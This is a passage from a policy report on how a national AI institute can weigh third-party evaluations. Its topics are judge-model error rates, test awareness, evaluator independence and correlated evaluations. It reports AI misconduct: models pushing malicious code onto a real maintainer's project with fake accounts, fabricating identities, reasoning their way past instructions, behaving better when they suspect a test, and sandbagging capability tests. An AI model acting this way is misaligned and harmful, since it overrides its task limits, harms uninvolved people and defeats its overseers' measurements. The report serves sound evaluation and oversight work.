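The remaining option is to replace the tasks regularly. This limits the damage from any leak, and the evaluator can publish the retired tasks so that outsiders can look for errors. Replacing simulated networks or tests that need unpublished vulnerabilities is expensive. New scores also cannot be compared with old ones unless the evaluator runs several models on both versions to see how the difficulty has changed.

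For a set of a few hundred questions, it is probably best for the evaluator to keep some hidden, replace those every few months, and have a second institute check them for errors. A network like Cooling Tower takes too long to replace, so our institute would do better to have AISI run the test on its behalf. In either case, our institute should ask for the logs of the successful runs, because a model can still fool the scorer of a secret test.

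## Why results about a model's behaviour are harder to carry over

Suppose grid operators next ask the ministry whether they can let a model maintain their software without supervision. The ministry needs to know whether the model would stay within its instructions, so the institute looks for a behaviour evaluation. It finds a report that the model overstepped in 4.6% of runs.

A successful hack shows that a model can do at least that much, but the institute can't treat 4.6% as a minimum or a maximum. The figure is an average over situations the evaluator made up. It also depends on how the evaluator defined overstepping and on how each run was judged, usually by a language model. The model may also have behaved differently because the situations looked like tests. Changing any of these can raise or lower the rate even though the model is the same.

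### Where the evaluator looks and what it counts

Suppose a model never oversteps on tasks it can finish within the rules, but oversteps in 20% of runs on tasks it can't. If half of one evaluator's tasks are impossible within the rules, that evaluator reports a rate of 10%. If a tenth of another evaluator's tasks are, the second evaluator reports 2%. The operators need the rate for their own mix of tasks, and neither evaluator knows that mix.

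Some evaluators choose difficult situations on purpose. Anthropic (2026) actively looked for serious misalignment by running simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is a good way to discover how models go wrong, but it gives little idea of how often that happens in ordinary work. AISI used two designs to test Mythos Preview for sabotage, and the model continued sabotage that was already under way but didn't start any.

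The definition of misconduct can matter as much as the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how far each went towards attacking outsiders. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, tried to deliver malicious code in 8% and influenced a human reviewer in 6%. An evaluator could reasonably report any of these as the rate of misconduct. All three rates may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in) before the exercise was due to end.

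### How the judge model changes the rate

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators often use a judge model to decide which ones show misbehaviour. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of bad transcripts that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of good transcripts that it passes. If the true rate of misbehaviour is π, the judge reports a rate of

r = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

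The first term is the misbehaviour that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms.

If a model misbehaves in 6.7% of runs, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 0.067 × 0.80 + 0.933 × 0.05, or about 10%, of the runs. A judge with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags about 5%. So two institutes with identical transcripts could publish rates that differ by a factor of two. Nearly half of the first judge's flags are false alarms, and it would flag 5% of runs even if the model never misbehaved.

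An evaluator that knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

π = (r + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

For the first judge this gives 0.05/0.75, and for the second 0.04/0.59. Both come to about 6.7%, apart from rounding.

The evaluator estimates the judge's error rates by having people label a sample of transcripts, and a small sample makes the correction very imprecise. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 transcripts that people consider innocent. Its true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 11%. With a reported rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rate could then be from zero to about 10%.

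A judge's error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. If a model writes a plausible excuse for what it is doing, a judge that reads its reasoning may accept the excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct in an earlier incident at the company because the model's faulty reasoning justified it. An evaluator should check its judge on transcripts from the model it is testing, and report both the false positive and false negative rates.

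### Judge models in the Network's joint exercises

In February 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran its second testing exercise, led by Singapore's institute. Participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and a judge model both scored the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the judge model's reliability varied too.

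The third exercise tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, again led by Singapore. It had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, but most were translations, so only about 160 were distinct. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or other material the agent opened contained a malicious instruction. The rest were requests that an agent could easily carry out in an unsafe way, such as sending a message when two contacts had the same name.

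Model A, the larger, closed-weight model, passed about 57% of tasks in its best language, and Model B, the smaller, open-weight model, passed about 35% in its best. The overall pass rate in English was about 40%, slightly higher than in the other languages, though for some models and risks the English rate was the same or lower. The highest pass rates in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99%. UK AISI takes the lower rates for agents as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe, but acknowledges that the models, topics and amounts of data differed between the exercises.

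The scoring rules are another reason for caution. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it refused an innocent request outright, even when the material contained a malicious instruction. On the requests that were easy to mishandle, it also failed if it couldn't use its tools. Some of Model B's failures may therefore show only that it was clumsy, which would worry a bank much less than a willingness to commit fraud.

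The two judge models disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of the transcripts. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the annotators because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. The real disagreement may be larger, since the annotators could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced them.

These figures aren't enough to correct a pass rate, because they combine wrong passes with wrong fails. If all of the first judge's disagreements had been wrong passes, it would have overstated the pass rate by 23 points. If they had been evenly split, the pass rate would have been right even though nearly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Anyone who uses such a judge needs both error rates for each language.

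Britain led the other strand, on hacking skills. Its participants found that the models ran into bugs in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Such bugs can also distort a behaviour test, because an agent has more reason to look for a forbidden way to do a task when a bug blocks the permitted one.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run.

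Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and ability to undermine oversight. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and weapons. Every model from either company except o3 showed some tendency to flatter.

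OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on whether they put the developer's instructions above the user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts and schemed. The Claude models did well at putting the developer's instructions first, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The scheming results were mixed. On the factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more. Which company's models look more honest depends on how the evaluator counts refusals.

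OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own models much better. Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, so they couldn't show how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The two sets of tests overlapped very little, so neither company's findings did much to confirm the other's. The findings are most useful for comparing models within one company's tests. Even then, that company's own models may have an advantage, because it has had longer to fix the problems those tests found.

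### When the model suspects a test

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests. It misbehaves at a rate *t* in those and at a rate *u* in the others. The evaluator sees

s = a·t + (1 − a)u.

If the model recognises 60% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those and 10% of the rest, its overall misbehaviour rate in testing is 4.6% (0.6% + 4%), which is the figure in the institute's report. Operators would see a rate of 10% in real use that the model doesn't mistake for a test.

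If a successor recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, its score falls to 1.9%. The developer could report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, even though the operators would notice no difference.

Awareness can also make a model seem more harmful than it is. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested will usually behave better, but one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack someone because it believes no real person can be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues measure these two suspicions separately. An evaluator who combines them can't tell whether the test overstates or understates the model's harmful behaviour. Models sometimes think they are in a simulation even when they aren't being tested. OpenAI found this in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

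Anthropic's own measurements suggest that awareness is rising. Its investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The institute can't simply use the 43% as *a* in the formula, because the model may recognise other tests without letting that affect a choice. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

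More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models in scenarios that the models couldn't reliably tell from real use. That is better evidence than finding none in an obvious test, but it covers only the scenarios AISI thought of, and the models are now old. An evaluator can also run more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and report the difference, which would give the institute some idea of the gap between *t* and *u*.

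Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions because a model showed too much awareness of being tested. When AISI's researchers replayed an incident involving Mythos 5 with other models, they left GPT-6 Astra out of their main findings because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In their separate set of 100 exercises, 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. Apollo Research had earlier made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw so much awareness in preliminary tests that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

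A model that recognises a capability test could also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A null result would then be worthless, however many tokens the evaluator had allowed. AISI tried ten detection methods in a game where one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions and another team had to find them. The second team couldn't reliably tell these models from the rest. Further training on even one correct demonstration brought back the hidden skill, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An institute relying on a null result should ask whether anyone tried such training. Outside evaluators usually can't do it without the developer's help.

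### Mythos 5 and the real developer

One of the best-documented cases of misbehaviour in a test happened by accident between 25 and 28 July 2026, when AISI was testing models' hacking skills with the internet switched on and their cyber safeguards off. After failing to solve a challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 looked for software that the target might use. It picked a project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test, submitted malicious code to it, and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer never accepted it, and AISI knows of no real harm.

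AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, according to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that the instructions for some challenges mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. A test with correct instructions might have produced less misconduct.

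In August, AISI was unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings, then published separate analyses on 23 October.

AISI's researchers replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, with another model simulating the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and was not involved in the test. With about four or more additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task with all 16 additions, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

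So a questionnaire would have made Mythos 5 look much safer than its conduct did. The wording of the question also affected how many models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in the main comparison said yes when the researchers asked whether an attack would harm real people, and often attacked anyway. The gap was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

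Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, because all the plainly bad arguments they found favoured carrying on. For example, Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have such files. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence of motivated reasoning is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

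Their 100 simulated exercises then tested whether the incident was a one-off.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason stated when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
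| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither model attacked, but their stated reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where an attack was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring if that reasoning is accurate.

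Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic studied the worst run in depth and examined the other eight. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of those eight, the model repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer. Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index.

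Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models were far less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop, but AISI's researchers can't confidently attribute it to training. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs.

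The formula for awareness shows that recognition alone could explain Mythos 5.1's score of 0.3% only if the model recognised nearly every test. If it never attacked when it recognised a test and otherwise attacked in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to score 0.3%. If it recognised 95%, its attack rate in the remaining tests would have to be 6%, a tenth of Mythos 5's. Near-total recognition is possible, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but some real improvement seems more likely. AISI is right that nobody can say how much the model improved.

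### What the institute can still use

A documented incident carries over best. The July attack happened on the real internet, so its realism isn't in question. It proves that Mythos 5, with internet access and no cyber safeguards, will sometimes attack outsiders to finish a task. The operators can't learn from it how often the model would overstep in maintenance work with its safeguards on. But the institute can still advise them to restrict what the model can reach and to have a person approve its changes, because that advice doesn't depend on knowing the rate.

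Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the setting as a simulation. Following that advice, the institute can report that GPT-6 Astra, against its instructions, tried to attack outsiders in about a third of AISI's simulated exercises. But the institute shouldn't predict the same rate on a real network, because Astra's output usually described its tool results as fake.

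Transcripts are also worth asking for, because the institute can apply its own definition of overstepping to them and have its own staff or judge model score them. But they will still only show behaviour in the evaluator's scenarios, which the model may have treated as tests. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Another institute could ask for similar terms.

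Comparisons between models in the same set-up are more reliable than the rates themselves. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, then

r₁ − r₂ = (Se + Sp − 1)(π₁ − π₂).

A judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would shrink a true gap of 20 points between models to 15 without changing their order. A small difference in the judge's errors could not explain the gap between Mythos 5's 60% and Sol's 7%. AISI used Opus 5 to classify every run, including Opus 5's own, so a second judge from another developer should score a sample.

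Such comparisons are unreliable when one model recognises tests much more often than the other. If a developer offers the operators a newer model because it scored lower, the institute should ask for the rate in runs where the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, and how the evaluator looked for such signs. If there are too few of those runs to give a useful rate, the operators should apply the old model's restrictions to the new one.

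## Who did the evaluation, and how free they were

All the checks so far rely on what the evaluator chose, or was allowed, to write down. Our institute can ask for the token budget, the failed runs and the judge's error rates. But an evaluator that fears losing access to the next model has a reason to leave out an awkward finding, and the developer may have had the right to remove one.

Few evaluators are fully independent or fully dependent, so it is more useful to split independence into parts that an outsider can check. For example, the British government funds AISI, so Anthropic can't cut AISI's budget. But Anthropic decides whether AISI gets a model before release, and in September Anthropic withheld one.

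| Question | How the answer can change a result |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | An evaluator that lives on a developer's fees may lose them after a harsh report. |
| Who chose the evaluator? | A developer can pick one whose earlier reports were mild. |
| Who controls access and time? | Three days with a model reveal less than three weeks, and an evaluator that wants the next model has a reason to be polite. |
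| Who may edit or block the report? | Readers may see only the findings that the developer let through. |
| Do staff own shares in the developer, or move between the two? | A bad finding can cost the people who report it money or a future job. |
| Who chose the questions? | An evaluator can answer honestly and still miss the problem, because nobody asked about it. |

A developer can bias the published results by choosing which evaluators may publish, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer hires five evaluators to estimate how often its model succeeds at an attack. The true rate is 50%, and their estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of the five estimates will be about 38% on average. If the developer lets only that evaluator publish, the published rate will be about 12 points too low on average.

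Contracts vary in how freely evaluators can publish. For its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies which terms they had given outside evaluators. In the freest arrangement, evaluators could publish after the release without the company's approval. In others, they could publish after a company review, or the company promised to print their report unredacted in its model card. In the least free, the company reviewed the report and then published it.

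More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and companies should limit redactions to a fixed period and to a short list of interests such as security and privacy. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Brundage and colleagues add a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor.

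### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence that such rules work comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many plants had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there, run with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

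Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so a lack of skill can't have been the main problem. Plants with the new audits cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties, cut theirs.

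Both the temptation to please whoever pays and the back-check probably carry over to AI. A second team could repeat a random tenth of an evaluator's runs on the same model snapshot, without telling the evaluator in advance which ones. That would catch invented or miscounted results, but it would be less effective at catching weak elicitation. Any competent technician can measure a smokestack's true emission level, whereas a model's score depends on the set-up, so a second team that gets a higher score may just have had a better scaffold.

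Random assignment is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors who could do the same job, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and a lottery might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking ability. The experiment also introduced all its changes together, so we can't tell from it whether central payment would work without the back-checks.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes paying assessors from a common fund. AI companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each for the top companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie compare the present arrangement to the one between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen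 and the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

The fund would settle the first two questions in the table but not the third. Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to let an auditor in, but an AI company can usually refuse an evaluator access to its model. Without that access, an evaluator with a guaranteed salary still has no results to report. Several of the best-known evaluators already take no fees from the companies they assess, so their weak point is access, and funding reform alone would do little for them.

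### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

Funding has caused the most trouble in AI evaluation when it was undisclosed. Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It did not disclose until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's impressive score on the benchmark, that OpenAI had paid for the work. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding.

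Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch had been wrong not to push harder for openness. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch was also preparing a holdout set, whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see, to check the results independently.

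None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation. Epoch's much lower score for the released o3 isn't good evidence of leaked answers either, because the two tests differed in other ways.

Still, anyone who relied on the December score thought OpenAI had no part in the test. If they had known otherwise, they could have treated the score as a developer's result on its own test and waited for the holdout. But the holdout had only about 50 problems, too few to detect a modest advantage from leaked answers. If a model solves 5 of 50, its true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

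Epoch has since published who owns the problems and who can see them. A receiving body should expect a similar statement with every result and be suspicious if the contract forbids one.

### The terms evaluators get

METR is funded by donations. It says it tries to remove conflicts of interest and, in its reports, discloses any that remain. AI companies give it model access and tokens, which are worth a lot to METR because it runs long agentic tests, but it could still pay its staff without them.

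For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then decide which non-public evidence METR published. METR was free to state its conclusions, but readers may not see the evidence for them.

Outside evaluators have usually had little time with the model. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one company said the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before a release was "more than three weeks", and another said "more than two weeks". METR needs one to two weeks for a single full evaluation, so even these periods leave little time for a second attempt. One METR staff member did get three weeks inside Anthropic to attack the systems that monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

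In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to embed evaluators, meaning that outside staff would work inside the company with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started on those terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. It is using Accenture as an evaluator too. Because Accenture is a large consulting firm, a receiving body should ask what other business the two do together.

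OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research has published its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as has Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
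| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Scoped to agreed questions about training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on any further request |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

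Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and had to approve each staff member involved. Transluce says it does not have employee-level access. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an additional restriction on Apollo. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but an employee's warning might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

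NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports more complaints. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't already approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

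These terms differ so much that the institute can learn very little from the label "embedded evaluator". Goodfire, for instance, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An institute shouldn't count Goodfire's findings as an outside audit, even if they are excellent.

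### Whether evaluators should work inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need to work inside the AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so long before there was a final version of the model, so testing the final version couldn't have caught them. Many risks also depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. And because models increasingly recognise tests, an evaluator needs evidence from training and from real internal work, which an outsider with access only to the finished model can't get.

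Apollo is one of the organisations that companies now embed, so it benefits from this argument. The argument is still persuasive, because most of the previous checks were limited by something that only the developer knows.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend largely on how much access auditors have. AAL-1, their recommended baseline for all frontier AI, describes the best practice at the start of 2026, when auditors could mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, take less on the company's word and examine the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

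The scale helps readers decide what claims a report can support. Transluce's work at OpenAI, however good, can't amount to the company-wide examination that AAL-2 requires. It could support the claim that the selected evaluations would have caught certain kinds of deception, but not the claim that OpenAI manages its risks well.

Critics worry that evaluators who work inside AI companies will lose their independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards that accountants must meet would probably require METR to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

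The point about authority seems the strongest. METR can disclose its friendships so that readers can take them into account, but disclosure doesn't give it a right to continued access. There is some evidence against the concern about social ties. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and NPR reports that it raised concerns in the field about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful models on its own. Some readers called for new regulation. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic might have said less. One uncomfortable report doesn't prove that METR never softens others, though. The people best able to evaluate these systems will also often have friends or former colleagues who build them, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants would leave very few evaluators to choose from.

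Embedding evaluators in the company seems worth the loss of independence if other evaluators stay outside. Embedded evaluators can see what happened in training, but their contracts might stop them from disclosing some of what they find. Outside evaluators can report such things because they don't need the company's permission to publish.

### Access and independence don't make an evaluator right

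Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure evaluation results are useful now that companies have promised access. The distinction between access and evidence is important. A reader told that "METR had access to internal models" learns that METR had an opportunity to find something, but not which runs it examined or what would have changed its mind.

Apollo's pilot goes some way towards this by testing specific claims that could turn out false, such as that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. But someone has to choose the claims, and a developer would naturally prefer those it expects to pass. METR's arrangement with OpenAI has a similar limit, because METR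 can set its own priorities only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where training rewards the model for successful behaviour.

An evaluator's competence needs to be checked separately from its independence. A university group with no ties to any developer might test the public version of a model, see it refuse to hack, and report that it can't. The group would be more independent than METR but still wrong. When METR began working inside Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

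The simplest way to judge an evaluator's competence is to look at what it has found before. The vulnerabilities that METR's staff member discovered at Anthropic are good evidence of skill at attacking monitors, but little evidence of skill at testing biological knowledge. A receiving body can also send an evaluator some clean transcripts mixed with a few that contain known cheating, and see how many of those few it catches. An evaluator that has never reported anything a developer disliked may have happened to test models with few problems, but it may also lack skill or freedom.

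### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

In Gujarat, the factories cut their pollution because a regulator was reading the reports. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for signs of the same effect in AI. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

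Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%). Governments or other policy bodies took up 40 of the 211 findings, which led to binding action in only one case.

The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a particular fix, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and credited the finding. A finding that the company quietly fixed would therefore count among the 154. Companies have reasons to keep fixes quiet, since describing a fix can help attackers and crediting an outsider means admitting the flaw. The true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86%, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

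The Belfer figures give no reason to assume that a developer has fixed a hole in a model's safeguards that an outsider found six months ago. Unless the developer has described the fix, the institute should treat the hole as still open or ask the evaluator to test it again.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include a period for fixing problems before findings are published. This delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that anyone could copy. But if the repair takes two months, a power company may rely for those months on a safeguard that the evaluator and the developer both know is broken. A receiving body that can keep such findings confidential should ask to hear about them before publication.

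### When three evaluators count as little more than one

Agreement among three evaluators adds less if they could all be wrong for the same reason, though it may still make a ministry feel safe when it can't decide whether to trust one evaluator.

Suppose that *n* evaluators each estimate a model's success rate. Their errors are equally large, with variance σ², and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

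σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If the errors were unrelated, the average of *m* estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the *n* evaluators are worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With three evaluators and a correlation of 0.7, *m* is 3/2.4, or 1.25. Adding more evaluators of the same kind hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.43. Two evaluators with a correlation of 0.2 count as 1.67, so they count for more than any number of evaluators correlated at 0.7.

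Shared errors weaken a null result even more. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous skill. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three do is 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%. Now suppose they use the same scaffold, and there is a 20% chance that it can't bring out the skill for anyone. If the scaffold works, each evaluator still has an independent 12.5% chance of missing the skill. Each one's overall risk is still 30%, and the ministry would see the same three reports as before, but the chance that all three miss the skill is now about 20%.

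Evaluators' results are less independent than they seem. Evaluators use the same public benchmarks, with the same broken tasks. OpenAI has asked outside evaluators to run a baseline in Codex, which probably improves each result but also makes the results more alike, and a fault in Codex would affect them all. Evaluators also tend to take the same developer's word for which snapshot of the model they have. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol rested partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so an institute that treats OpenAI's and METR's findings as independent counts some of OpenAI's evidence twice.

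Estimating *r* for a given pair of evaluators requires many cases where both made a prediction and the truth later came out, and AI evaluation has few of those. The institute can still list what two evaluations have in common: the tasks, the scaffold, the judge model, the snapshot, and anything the developer told both evaluators. If they share most of these, the institute should treat the second evaluation mainly as a check for calculation errors and chance results in the first.

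This also suggests whom to ask for another opinion. If AISI has reported that a model failed on Cooling Tower, an evaluator that builds its own network and scaffold will add more than two that reuse AISI's. OpenAI's embedded assessors, Apollo, METR and Transluce, will be harder to judge, because they are separate organisations asking different questions but will all work from models and records that OpenAI let them see. If all three report good news, an institute should find out whether anyone outside OpenAI has reached the same view from other evidence.

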